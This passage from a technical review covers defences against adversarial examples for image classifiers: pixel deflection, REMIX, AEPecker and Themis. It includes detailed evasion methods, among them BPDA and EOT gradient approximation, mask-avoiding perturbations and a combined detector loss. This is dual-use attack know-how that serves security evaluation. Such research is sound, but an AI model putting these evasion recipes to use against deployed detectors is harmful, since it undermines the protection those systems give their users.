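On ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the method kept the right label for 98.3% of normal images. It raised accuracy on Carlini-Wagner L2 examples from 4.8% to 92.7%, on JSMA examples from 25.5% to 91.5%, and on DeepFool examples from 26.3% to 86.3%. A majority vote over ten runs raised these to 98.0%, 97.0% and 90.3%. The examples were probably so close to the decision boundary that a little noise and smoothing moved them back across it, since replacing 0.1% of the pixels can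 hardly remove an attack that covers the whole image.

*REMIX*, a conference poster by Chen, Chen and Yu (2018), describes a defence that replaces every pixel. It randomly divides the pixel positions into groups, two for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, and makes one copy of the image per group with that group masked. A neural network trained on masked images fills in each copy. The final image takes each pixel from the copy in which it was masked, so none of the attacker's values is copied into it. Those values still affect it indirectly, because the network predicts each pixel from others that the attacker may have changed. An optional second network denoises the image beforehand.

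Chen and colleagues tested κ up to 40 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, but only against oblivious attackers. At most confidence levels, masking and inpainting recovered more labels than the denoising network from MagNet, an earlier defence. Chen and colleagues also suggested that differences among the filled-in copies could help detect adversarial examples, which is similar to the idea behind Themis. *ME-Net* (2019) kept the random masking but rebuilt the image by matrix estimation, which fills gaps by assuming the image has a simple overall structure.

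### Gradients for a step that has none

To change the label of g(x), an attacker who knows about a repair step g needs to know how the loss f(g(x)) responds to each pixel of x. By the chain rule, this requires the derivatives of g. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and a total variation solver has no simple formula for its derivative. If the repair uses random masks, a gradient computed for one mask may mislead under the next. Athalye and colleagues call such missing or misleading gradients obfuscated. They examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of these completely and one partly.

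Their answer to missing derivatives is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A repair step should leave an image almost unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and a function that returns its input unchanged has a derivative of 1. The attacker runs the real repair step forwards but treats it as if it had done nothing when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

If g changes the image too much for this, the attacker can use any differentiable function that resembles g, again only on the backward pass. Using the substitute on the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

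Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the randomness. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it for physical objects, which a camera sees from changing angles. They used it to 3D-print a turtle that a network labelled "rifle" in 82% of 100 photographs. The attacker optimises the average loss over all the random transformations t that the defence might apply. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

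∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where t₁ to tₖ are random draws that the attacker renews at every step. The attacker has to know how the defender draws the masks, but not which mask will come up. He, Li and Song's attack on region-based classification uses the same idea, with random noise as the transformation.

For a defence that drops pixels and rebuilds them, the two techniques combine into

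gradient ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x, Mᵢ).

The attacker draws k masks, rebuilds the image under each, computes the classifier's gradient at each rebuilt image, and adjusts the original pixels along the average gradient.

### One gradient step by hand

Take an "image" of three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.6, 0.4), and let the true class's margin be F(z) = z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ − 0.1, which has gradient (z₂, z₁ + z₃, z₂). The defence drops one random pixel and fills the gap with the average of its neighbours. This filling is easy to differentiate, unlike total variation minimisation, so one can compare BPDA with the exact answer. Suppose the attacker draws two masks.

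| Dropped pixel | Rebuilt image | Margin | BPDA gradient | Exact gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.08 | (0.3, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.6, 0, 0.6) |
| Left | (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.50 | (0.6, 1.0, 0.6) | (0, 1.6, 0.6) |
| Average | | 0.29 | (0.45, 0.8, 0.45) | (0.3, 0.8, 0.6) |

For a single mask, the BPDA gradient can be far from the exact gradient. When the defence drops the middle pixel, that pixel's original value has no effect on the outcome, but BPDA gives it the largest derivative, and the two gradients are 55 degrees apart. Averaged over the two masks, the gradients are only 12 degrees apart, because the errors partly cancel.

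To lower the margin, the attacker subtracts a tenth of the average BPDA gradient from x, which gives (0.155, 0.52, 0.355). The margin is now 0.03 with the middle pixel dropped and 0.36 with the left pixel dropped, so the average has fallen from 0.29 to 0.19. The attacker then draws new masks and repeats the step. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the search took to converge.

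### Zero accuracy

Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA and EOT to attack total variation minimisation and image quilting, another of Guo and colleagues' methods, which rebuilds the image from patches of clean photographs. Against the strongest of these defences, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the chosen wrong label every time. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a network that normally classifies 78% of images correctly.

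The perturbation was 1% as long as the image, a sixth of the size in Guo and colleagues' comparison with adversarial training. This corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.005 per value, or about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps. (One passage gives 0.05, which must be a misprint: no value exceeds 1, so 1% of the image's length can't amount to more than 0.01 per value.)

Random erasing followed by non-differentiable restoration had already failed against an informed attacker about two years before the first version of Themis. Guo and colleagues' measurements still hold for attackers who don't know that the image is rebuilt, but their argument about informed attackers doesn't, because randomness and non-differentiability together were not enough to stop one.

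In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini defeated pixel deflection in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They used BPDA to handle the pixel swaps and PGD to search for adversarial examples, changing each value by at most 4/255. Accuracy dropped to 0%. Because the defence is random, they counted a targeted attack as a success only if the defended network gave the chosen label nine times out of ten, and 97% of attacks met that standard. BPDA suits this defence well because swapping 0.1% of the pixels leaves g(x) very close to x.

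Athalye and Carlini also rejected the kind of test that the defence had passed. They pointed out that many earlier schemes already stopped oblivious attackers, and that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Athalye and colleagues had listed signs that a test is too weak. For example, an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, so a lower success rate means that the search is getting stuck. They also did not accept slow attacks as evidence of robustness. A defence that takes ten seconds to break is not more robust, for that reason alone, than one that takes one second.

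### From repair to detection

Guo and colleagues' system was a repair defence. It classified the rebuilt image without comparing it with the input, so an attacker needed a wrong label only after rebuilding. To evade a detector that compares the two, the attacker must get the same wrong label on both. In the linear model this is no harder, because the input contains the whole perturbation and the rebuilt image contains only part of it. Real networks may not behave this way, and if a detector raises an alarm when any one of many masks changes the label, the wrong label must survive every mask. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't transfer directly to such a detector.

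In 2018, attackers could also defeat some detectors simply by raising κ, the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Sharma and Chen (2018) did this to feature squeezing in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted L2 version of the attack evaded feature squeezing 32% of the time at κ = 10, 78% at κ = 30, 96% at κ = 50 and 100% at κ = 70. The average L2 size of the change to the image rose from 0.27 at κ = 10 to 1.42 at κ = 50, which is still only about 6.5 brightness steps per value. Athalye and colleagues found much the same for a detector that uses the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours inside the network. It classified 97% of high-confidence adversarial examples as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

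Xu and colleagues proposed adding randomness to strengthen feature squeezing. They tested this on MNIST with an adaptive attack from *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017). The attack, which restarts from many random points, beat the fixed detector 68% of the time. When Xu and colleagues drew the cutoff between black and white at random around 0.5, the attack's success rate fell to 17%. They then ran the attack against three cutoffs at once, in effect a small version of EOT, and its success rate rose to 46.5%.

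The attack didn't limit the size of its perturbations, so many of the resulting images were hard to recognise. When Xu and colleagues capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, the untargeted attack beat the fixed detector only 1% of the time. But they applied the cap by clipping the perturbations, and Shirian and colleagues' results for L1 attacks suggest that an attacker who searched under the cap from the start would do better.

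## 2018 to 2019: AEPecker, which finds and repaints the extreme pixels of L0 attacks

The defences of 2017 and early 2018 mostly blurred the whole image or replaced pixels at random. AEPecker instead looks for the pixels that an L0 attack has probably changed and repaints those. *Countermeasures Against L0 Adversarial Examples Using Image Processing and Siamese Networks* (Zuo, Luo and Zeng, 2018) described an earlier design. Zuo and colleagues presented the finished system in September 2019 at RAID, a security conference.

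AEPecker relies on L0 attacks pushing the few pixels they change towards the ends of the brightness range, and on those pixels tending to be scattered across the image. Xu and colleagues had measured the first effect when they tested feature squeezing. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changed about 2% of the pixels. Its largest change to any one value averaged 0.65 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.04 for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

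The system's pre-processor marks suspicious values and inpaints them to produce a repaired copy of the image. A detector then compares the image with the copy and decides whether the image is adversarial. If the detector flags the image, the classifier labels the repaired copy. Otherwise it labels the original.

### Choosing what to repaint

For a colour image, the pre-processor goes through five steps:

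1. Rescale the image so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A value v becomes (v − min) / (max − min).
2. In each of the three colour channels, flag every value below a lower bound α.
3. Flag every value above an upper bound β too, unless the pixel's other two values are both above a third bound, γ.
4. Find the connected regions of flagged values in each channel, and remove from the mask any region larger than a set shape.
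5. Inpaint each channel separately, using that channel's own mask.

The exceptions in steps 3 and 4 protect normal image content. A pixel that is bright in all three channels is nearly white and often belongs to the sky or a strongly lit surface. A large block of extreme values is more likely to be an object such as a black car than an attack, because an attack's scattered changes rarely form a block. Zuo and colleagues set γ to 0.7 from experience and tried values of α from 0 to 0.2 and β from 0.6 to 0.8.

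The AEPecker paper gives the example of a pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.32, 0.56, 0.62), which an attack changes to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, the red and green values lie between the bounds, so the pre-processor leaves them alone. The blue value is above β and the other two are below γ, so the pre-processor flags it. If no large flagged region surrounds the pixel, the blue value stays in the mask. Inpainting then ignores the 0.96 and estimates a new value from the blue values nearby. If the estimate is 0.63, the repaired pixel is (0.33, 0.55, 0.63), and the L2 size of the change to this pixel falls from 0.34 to 0.02. The small changes to red and green remain but hardly matter.

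### Telea's inpainting method

AEPecker fills the gaps with a method from Telea (2004), *An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method*. The method fills the pixels in each gap in order of their distance from its original edge, nearest first, so that it can use earlier pixels to fill later ones.

To fill a pixel p, the method takes every known pixel q within a small neighbourhood and extends the local brightness trend from q to p. Suppose q is two places to the left of p and has a blue value of 0.58, and blue rises by 0.02 per pixel in that area. The estimate from q is then 0.58 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.62. The new value is a weighted average of all these estimates:

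I(p) = Σ w(p, q) [I(q) + ∇I(q) · (p − q)] / Σ w(p, q).

Here I(q) is the known value, ∇I(q) is the slope of the brightness at q, and w(p, q) is the weight, which is the product of three factors. The first is larger for pixels along the direction in which the filling advances. The second is 1 divided by the squared distance, so a pixel two places away counts a quarter as much as an adjacent one. The third is larger for pixels at about the same depth relative to the hole's edge.

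Telea found that the method visibly blurs the picture when a hole is more than 10 to 15 pixels thick, so step 4 of the pre-processor also helps by keeping the holes small. Zuo and colleagues cite Telea as recommending a size of three to ten pixels for the shape in that step, but in Telea's method this range describes the neighbourhood that supplies the estimates, not the hole. They don't report the size they used for the shape.

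The mask can afford some false flags, since inpainting does little harm to normal pixels in smooth areas.

### How well the repair works

Zuo and colleagues tested the repair on 1,000 successful adversarial examples from each of two attacks. On CIFAR-10, they ran the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack against a network of Carlini and Wagner's design, which has 78.9% accuracy on normal test images, and JSMA against a 32-layer ResNet, which has 92.0%. They used only images the network had classified correctly, so accuracy was 100% before the attack and 0% after it. The table gives the accuracy after repair, with Carlini-Wagner L0 first and JSMA second.

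| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.6 | 81.3% / 90.0% | 86.9% / 81.2% | 84.2% / 63.2% |
| β = 0.7 | 80.5% / 94.1% | 87.3% / 88.8% | 86.5% / 74.5% |
| β = 0.8 | 76.0% / 96.1% | 86.2% / 91.2% | 86.5% / 77.3% |

The best results were 87.3% for Carlini-Wagner L0 and 96.1% for JSMA, but they come from different settings, which Zuo and colleagues chose using the same images they report results for. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to choose one setting. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, the results are modestly lower, at 86.2% and 91.2%.

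Raising α has different effects on the two attacks because JSMA, in these experiments, only brightens pixels. At α = 0, the pre-processor flags no dark pixels, since no value can be below zero. Raising α against JSMA mostly makes the pre-processor repaint normal dark pixels, which reduces accuracy from 96.1% to 77.3% at β = 0.8. Flagging dark pixels helps against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which can darken pixels as well as brighten them.

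Repair also lowered the ResNet's accuracy on 1,000 normal images from 100% to 95.6%. Zuo and colleagues don't give α and β for this test or report the drop in accuracy for the other CIFAR-10 network. They suggest that the ResNet tolerates inpainting errors better, which would explain part of the gap between the two attacks.

They compared inpainting with two general ways of removing noise. A median filter restored the right label for 79.8% of the Carlini-Wagner examples and 85.3% of the JSMA examples. Inpainting at the compromise setting restored about six percentage points more of each. The other method, SVD compression, rewrites an image as a sum of simple patterns and discards the weakest. It restored at most 44.5% and 27.4%, presumably because strong isolated specks are not among the weak patterns it discards. Inpainting's modest advantage over median filtering may depend on the network.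 Xu and colleagues used a median filter with a different CIFAR-10 network, a DenseNet, and got results close to those of inpainting on Carlini-Wagner L0 examples.

On MNIST, inpainting restored 88.2% of the Carlini-Wagner examples and 86.1% of the JSMA examples, and accuracy on normal digits fell only from 100% to 99.7%. A 2018 defence by Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, based on the Fourier transform, reached 72.8% on Carlini-Wagner L0 examples. For digits, the 2018 design of AEPecker instead turned the image black and white and then applied an operation called opening, which deletes every white area too small to contain a given shape. Zuo and colleagues reported 91.6% for JSMA with this method, higher than the later figure for inpainting, although they had generated the examples with different software.

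Read literally, the published algorithm would never repaint a white speck on the black background of an MNIST digit, the most obvious kind of L0 change to such an image. The background fills most of the image, and with α = 0.1 the pre-processor flags all of it, along with the speck. Because the algorithm keeps dark and bright values in one mask, the two form one large connected region, which step 4 removes. The version that produced the MNIST results must keep dark and bright values apart in some way, but Zuo and colleagues say only that the greyscale algorithm is very similar to the colour one.

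### A network that compares two images

Feature squeezing detects an attack by comparing two lists of class probabilities with a fixed formula. AEPecker instead trains a separate network to compare the image with its repaired copy. This is a Siamese network, made of two copies of one network with identical weights. Each copy turns one of the two images into a short list of numbers, and the detector flags the image if the Euclidean distance D between the lists is above a threshold τ.

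The training method comes from Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun's *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* (2006). They trained a network to place similar images close together and dissimilar ones far apart, using labels that specify which images are similar. In one experiment, they shifted handwritten 4s and 9s sideways by up to six pixels and labelled the shifted copies of each digit as similar. The trained network placed shifted copies of new digits close together, even though a shift changes a large share of the pixels.

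Their contrastive loss for one pair of images is

L = (1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½ max(0, m − D)²,

where Y is 0 for a similar pair and 1 for a dissimilar pair, and m is a distance that dissimilar pairs should reach. (Hadsell and colleagues call m the margin, but it has nothing to do with the margin between two classes.) In AEPecker, every pair consists of an image and its repaired copy. Y is 0 if the image is normal and 1 if it is adversarial.

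If m = 1, a normal pair at distance 0.2 has a loss of ½ × 0.04 = 0.02, and training pulls the two outputs closer together. An adversarial pair at the same distance has a loss of ½ × 0.64 = 0.32, and training pushes the outputs apart until they are at least 1 apart, where the loss is zero. Hadsell and colleagues compare the first term to a spring that only pulls, and the second to a spring that only pushes, and only when the outputs are less than m apart. Without the second term, the network could reduce the loss to zero by giving the same output for every image.

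Each copy of AEPecker's small network has two convolutional layers with 64 filters each, a pooling layer, two fully connected layers and a final softmax over ten numbers. Training uses only the pair labels, so these ten numbers don't stand for the ten image classes. Two softmax outputs are at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, so the loss can reach zero only if m is no larger than that. Zuo and colleagues don't report m or τ. Training each detector on 10,000 normal and 10,000 adversarial images took about 8 minutes for MNIST and 23 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card. Checking a CIFAR-10 image takes about half a millisecond.

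### Detection results

On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on Carlini-Wagner L0 examples caught 97.1% of new ones and wrongly flagged 5.5% of normal images. A detector trained on JSMA examples caught 99.7% and flagged none of 1,000 normal images. On MNIST, the detection rates were 99.5% for Carlini-Wagner L0 and 99.7% for JSMA, with false positive rates of 0.7% and 0.1%.

A false positive rate of 5.5% is high if attacks are rare, but a false alarm does less harm here than in a system that rejects flagged images. AEPecker still labels the repaired copy, and the repair usually preserves the right label.

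Running the detector first spares most normal images from repair. In the JSMA test, 95.6% of normal images would have the right label if every image were repaired, compared with all 1,000 if only flagged images were. However, the classifier mislabels any adversarial image that the detector misses. The detector missed only 0.3% of JSMA examples, so accuracy on those examples would be at least 95.8%, compared with 96.1% if every image were repaired. These figures combine separate tests of the detector and the repair step, because Zuo and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the two together.

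To compare their method with earlier detectors, they trained one detector per dataset on both attacks at once and used published figures for feature squeezing and NIC. NIC, a 2019 detector by Ma and colleagues, checks whether a network's internal activity follows its normal patterns.

| Dataset | Detector | False positive rate | Carlini-Wagner L0 detected | JSMA detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
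| CIFAR-10 | AEPecker | 2.0% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature squeezing | 4.9% | 98.1% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | NIC | 3.8% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| MNIST | AEPecker | 0.4% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| MNIST | Feature squeezing | 4.0% | 91.1% | 100% |
| MNIST | NIC | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |

AEPecker has the lowest false positive rate on both datasets and the highest detection rates on CIFAR-10. The comparison favours it, though, because AEPecker was trained on thousands of examples of the same attacks used in the test, while feature squeezing sets its threshold from normal images alone. The target networks also differed. Xu and colleagues attacked a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, while Zuo and colleagues attacked the ResNet and the weaker Carlini-Wagner network.

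The transfer tests partly address the objection about training. A CIFAR-10 detector trained only on JSMA examples caught 99.4% of Carlini-Wagner L0 examples, and one trained only on Carlini-Wagner L0 examples caught 98.7% of JSMA examples. On MNIST the figures were 96.3% and 95.4%. Because each attack had its own target network, the detectors also transferred between classifiers. Oddly, the JSMA-trained detector caught more Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 (99.4%) than the detector trained on them (97.1%). It may have flagged more images of every kind, but Zuo and colleagues give no false positive rates for the transfer tests.

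Both attacks leave bright, isolated specks, so transfer between them is weak evidence of transfer to other kinds of attack. Zuo and colleagues leave L∞ attacks, other classifier designs and larger images, such as ImageNet photographs, to future work.

### Rounding works as well as repainting

One experiment casts doubt on the obvious explanation of how the detector works. Zuo and colleagues replaced inpainting with bit-depth reduction, the rounding step from feature squeezing. Rounding repairs L0 attacks poorly. In the example pixel, rounding to 3 bits moves the altered blue value from 0.96 to 1.00, further from the original 0.62. On CIFAR-10, the best setting restored the right label for only 27.1% of JSMA examples and 56.6% of Carlini-Wagner L0 examples.

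When the detector used rounded copies instead of inpainted ones, it caught 99.6% of JSMA examples and 99.4% of Carlini-Wagner L0 examples, at a false positive rate of 2.1%. This is at least as good as the inpainting detector trained on both attacks, so the better repair hardly helped detection. Feature squeezing with bit-depth reduction alone had caught 4.1% and 36.5% respectively, at a false positive rate of 5%.

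Zuo and colleagues credit the Siamese design. A simpler possibility is that the network learned to recognise the specks. Rounding leaves an altered value of 1.0 unchanged, so the image and its copy are identical at the most heavily altered values. They differ mainly at ordinary pixels, as a normal image and its copy would. The network must therefore respond to something else about adversarial images. For example, it could learn features that distinguish rounded images from unrounded ones but affect the output only when specks are present. The distance D would then be large for adversarial pairs and small for normal ones, even though rounding had removed none of the attack.

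The 2018 design supports the same conclusion, because its detector did not use inpainting. Zuo and colleagues compared each digit with a black-and-white version and each colour picture with a version in only a few colours. These conversions restored the right label for fewer than 40% of JSMA examples, but the detector caught 99.7% of all JSMA examples on MNIST and 99.4% on CIFAR-10.

Other detectors could recognise JSMA examples without a second image. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt two detectors trained to tell adversarial images from normal ones, and both caught JSMA examples with nearly 100% accuracy. Zuo and colleagues don't report training AEPecker's small network on the image alone, which would have been a useful control. Their evidence suggests that erasing and restoring pixels matters for the repair, but the detector may not depend on it.

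### The adaptive tests

Zuo and colleagues ran two tests with an attacker who knows about AEPecker. For both, they adapted a method that He and colleagues used in 2017 against feature squeezing.

Because rounding gives no useful gradient, He and colleagues ran an ordinary L2 attack that ignored the rounding, and after every step they checked whether the current image still fooled the classifier once rounded. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful example closest to the original. On MNIST with one-bit rounding, this worked for every image, but the average L2 size of the change was 3.86, compared with 1.38 without rounding. On CIFAR-10 with three-bit rounding, it also worked every time, and the L2 size rose from 0.214 to 0.945. Nothing steers the search towards images that survive rounding, and He and colleagues warned that the method isn't guaranteed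 to succeed in general.

In the first AEPecker test, Zuo and colleagues measured what share of the altered pixels were extreme. They ran the L0 attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images and followed the last ten steps of each search. As the number of altered pixels fell, the extreme share rose to about 90%. They then restarted the search whenever the share went above 80%, to look for a less extreme solution. Only 5% of attempts kept the share below 80%.

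The 90% is less striking because this test used generous bounds. An extreme value was one below 0.2 or 0.3, or above 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the setting. If a pixel counts as extreme when any of its three values does, then 88% to 94% of random colours are extreme. Colours in photographs are not random, so the right baseline is the share of unaltered pixels that are extreme, which Zuo and colleagues don't report. The rise during the search is better evidence, since it links higher amplitude directly to fewer altered pixels.

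In the second test, the attack took the repair into account. After each step, Zuo and colleagues inpainted the current image and checked whether the result still fooled the classifier. If a search failed, they started again, up to ten times per image. The attack succeeded on 7 of 100 images, and the final images had fewer than 2% of their pixels altered. Zuo and colleagues compare this 7% with the 100% success rate that He and colleagues achieved against feature squeezing, and conclude that AEPecker is much more resilient.

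That comparison is unfair. When He and colleagues attacked the complete feature-squeezing detector, they computed gradients through both the original image and the median-filtered copy, and relied on restarts only for the rounded copy. Zuo and colleagues computed no gradients through the repair, so nothing guided their search towards examples that would survive it. The search also worked against them, because an attack that only minimises the number of altered pixels pushes those pixels towards the extreme values that AEPecker repaints.

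The attack depends on luck, so its 7% success rate partly reflects the small number of restarts, which was only ten. If every restart had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.7%, and 100 restarts would succeed on about half of the images. The real figure for 100 restarts would probably be lower, because some images are harder than others.

It is also unclear what the 7% measures. Zuo and colleagues describe these attacks as evading detection, but the check they describe involves only the repaired image and the classifier, not the Siamese network. An image that fools the classifier both before and after repair defeats AEPecker if the system labels flagged images, because the label is wrong whether or not the image is flagged. A system that refuses flagged images might still stop it.

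### Changes that the mask leaves alone

An attacker who knows the masking rule can work out which changes will survive the repair, without searching at random. The pre-processor never flags a pure white pixel, (1, 1, 1), because although each value is above β, the other two are above γ. The same holds for (0.75, 0.75, 1), so the exemption covers a range of pale colours. An attacker could therefore turn pixels white, though this may take more pixels than choosing colours freely.

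The pre-processor also misses large clusters of altered pixels. Suppose the shape in step 4 is a 3 × 3 square, and the attacker paints a 4 × 4 block pure red, (1, 0, 0). If α is above zero, the pre-processor flags all 16 pixels in all three channels, then removes each flagged region from the mask because it is too large. The block covers 1.6% of a CIFAR-10 image, about as many pixels as the scattered attacks change. The pre-processor can miss a lone speck for the same reason if the speck touches a large area of extreme values in the same channel, such as a dark background.

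A third option is to avoid extreme values altogether. The Carlini-Wagner attack already keeps pixels between 0 and 1 by setting each one to ½(tanh w + 1). To keep altered values between α and β, the attacker can replace this with

α + (β − α) · ½(tanh w + 1).

The bounds apply after step 1, so in a low-contrast image the attacker has to adjust them to the image's range. With such a cap, the attacker has to alter more pixels, a trade-off that later L0 attacks explored. Zuo and colleagues didn't try a cap, which is a much more direct test than restarting a search with nothing to steer it away from extremes. They did recognise the issue, and wrote that designers of new attacks would have to balance the number of altered pixels against their amplitude.

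In all three cases the repaired copy still contains the whole attack. The classifier will usually mislabel it, although repainting normal pixels might restore the right label if the example is near the decision boundary.

The detector may still catch these images. The experiment with rounding showed that the Siamese network can flag an image even when its processed copy still contains the altered pixels, so it might also flag white specks or red blocks. But it trained on scattered, mostly extreme changes, and Zuo and colleagues report no test on anything else. The detector is certain to miss an image only if the pre-processor changes nothing, because both copies of the network then receive the same image and D is zero. In most photographs the pre-processor would repaint at least a few normal pixels, so the outcome would depend on what the network has learned.

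### A loss that includes the detector

The most important missing test is an attack that targets the Siamese network directly. Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2017 how to build one. Their method treats the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". The ordinary classes keep their logits, and the extra class gets the logit

(Z_D + 1) × (the highest ordinary logit),

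where Z_D is positive when the detector flags the image and negative when it doesn't. For AEPecker, Z_D could be D − τ. If the highest ordinary logit is 6 and D is 0.2 above the threshold, the extra class scores 7.2 and wins. If D is 0.1 below the threshold, it scores 5.4 and loses. An attack that makes the combined classifier choose a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled the classifier and evaded the detector at once.

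One detector that Carlini and Wagner defeated this way was a separate network that Gong and colleagues had trained to tell adversarial images from normal ones. On MNIST, it caught 98% of adversarial images when the attacker didn't know about it. The combined attack evaded it every time, and the average L2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the increase was below 5%.

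AEPecker adds a repair step between the image and part of the detector, but this step does little to block gradients. The repair is deterministic, so an attacker doesn't need to average over random outcomes. Once the mask is fixed, Telea's formula is a weighted sum of known values with weights that depend only on position, so its derivatives are exact and easy to compute. Only the choice of mask is discontinuous, and an attacker can avoid triggering it by keeping altered values between α and β. Since the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack calls the L2 attack repeatedly, the attacker could use the combined classifier in every call.

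Zuo and colleagues called this kind of attack an open question and planned to investigate it. Without results from such an attack, the 7% is only a lower bound on what an informed attacker can achieve against AEPecker.

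## 2020 to 2021: Themis, which erases random pixels to expose L2 attacks

AEPecker looks for pixels that stand out. An L2 attack produces few of these because it spreads small changes over most of the image. Themis therefore erases pixels at random, fills the gaps, and checks how the classifier's output changes. *Erase and Restore* (Zuo and Zeng, 2020) described the first version, and the final version appeared at the ASIA CCS security conference in June 2021.

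Themis is based on the reasoning that the altered pixels of an L2 example fool the classifier only by acting together, so erasing some of them at random should break the attack. Choosing the pixels at random also leaves the attacker no rule to exploit. By contrast, CIIDefence, a 2019 system that also uses inpainting, chooses its mask from a map of the regions that most affect the classifier's output, and an attacker might predict that map.

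### Erasing alone, and erasing with inpainting

Zuo and Zeng first tested the idea on normal images. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that a 32-layer ResNet had classified correctly and erased between 50 and 150 of the 1,024 pixels in each (about 5% to 15%). With the gaps left unfilled, accuracy fell from 100% to 35.9% with 50 pixels erased and to 24.2% with 150. When they filled the gaps with Telea's method, which AEPecker also uses, accuracy recovered to between 90.5% and 96.6%.

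They then made three Carlini-Wagner L2 examples from each image, with the confidence parameter κ at 0, 0.4 and 1.0. After erasing and inpainting, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 3.1% and 7.1%. The rate was lowest with 10% of the pixels erased, so Themis erases 10%. In a test with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a 50-layer ResNet, they erased and restored 5% of the pixels. The network then labelled 96.3% of normal images correctly, and 4.1% of attacks still worked.

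The adversarial examples were more fragile than the linear model predicts. In the earlier example, with an original margin of 9 and a tenth of the pixels erased, about half of the κ = 1 attacks would survive, but here at most 7.1% did. Curved boundaries could explain part of the gap, and so could larger margins, because the κ an attack needs grows in proportion to the original image's margin.

A crude detector based on these figures would erase and restore each image once and raise an alarm if the label changed. On the CIFAR-10 images, it would catch 93% to 97% of the attacks but also flag 3.4% to 9.5% of normal images. Repeating the test with more masks and flagging any change would raise more false alarms. If each mask independently changed a normal image's label 5% of the time, eleven masks would flag 43% of normal images. The true figure would be lower, because the same few ambiguous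 images would account for most of the changes, but a detector that uses many masks needs a better way to combine the results.

### From one image to 120 numbers

Themis repeats the procedure eleven times and leaves the combining to a second, trained classifier:

1. Draw a random mask that covers about 10% of the pixels, erase them and inpaint the gaps.
2. Repeat with new masks until there are eleven restored copies.
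3. Run the target network on the input and on all eleven copies, and keep the full list of class scores each time.
4. Join the twelve lists into one feature vector.
5. Pass the vector to the trained classifier, which labels the input normal or adversarial.

For example, a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship might have a margin of 9. In Zuo and Zeng's experiments, the attacker always targets the next class on the list, which for a ship is "truck". If the attack runs at κ = 0.4 and the other eight classes have negligible scores, the network gives the altered picture a probability of 0.60 for "truck" and 0.40 for "ship".

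Themis erases about 100 pixels and fills them in. By the linear formula, "ship" now leads by 0.54 on average, a probability of 0.63. Inpainting errors differ from mask to mask, so most of the eleven copies give "ship" a probability between about 0.51 and 0.74, and one or two may still come out as "truck". The feature vector starts with ten probabilities that favour "truck", followed by the copies' 110, which mostly favour "ship". For the unaltered picture, all twelve lists of ten would give "ship" more than 0.999.

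ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the joined lists would contain 12,000 numbers. Themis shortens them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most and describes each point by its position along them. Themis applies PCA to a very small set, the twelve score lists of a single image. It keeps ten components, so the joined lists again contain 120 numbers.

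PCA preserves the disagreement between the input and its copies but loses the names of the classes, since each image gets its own axes. For example, if the network is certain of the wrong class on the input and certain of the right class on all eleven copies, the lists occupy two points, √2 (about 1.41) apart. PCA normally subtracts the mean, which here lies a twelfth of the way from the copies to the input. Along the first component, the input therefore sits at 1.30 and each copy at −0.12, and the other nine components are zero. A normal image whose outputs all agree has zeros everywhere.

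Zuo and Zeng trained two kinds of classifier on these vectors, a support vector machine (SVM) and AdaBoost. An SVM finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups of training examples. Theirs uses a radial basis function, which measures how close a new vector is to the training vectors and so allows a curved boundary. AdaBoost combines many simple classifiers by a weighted vote and trains each new one mainly on the examples earlier ones got wrong.

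### Detection rates

For each target network, Zuo and Zeng made 5,000 successful attacks at each of the three values of κ and collected 15,000 normal images that the network classified correctly. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. The 2020 version gives these results for Carlini-Wagner L2:

| Images and target network | Detector | False positive rate | Detected, κ = 0 | κ = 0.4 | κ = 1.0 |
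| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner network | SVM | 0.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner network | AdaBoost | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
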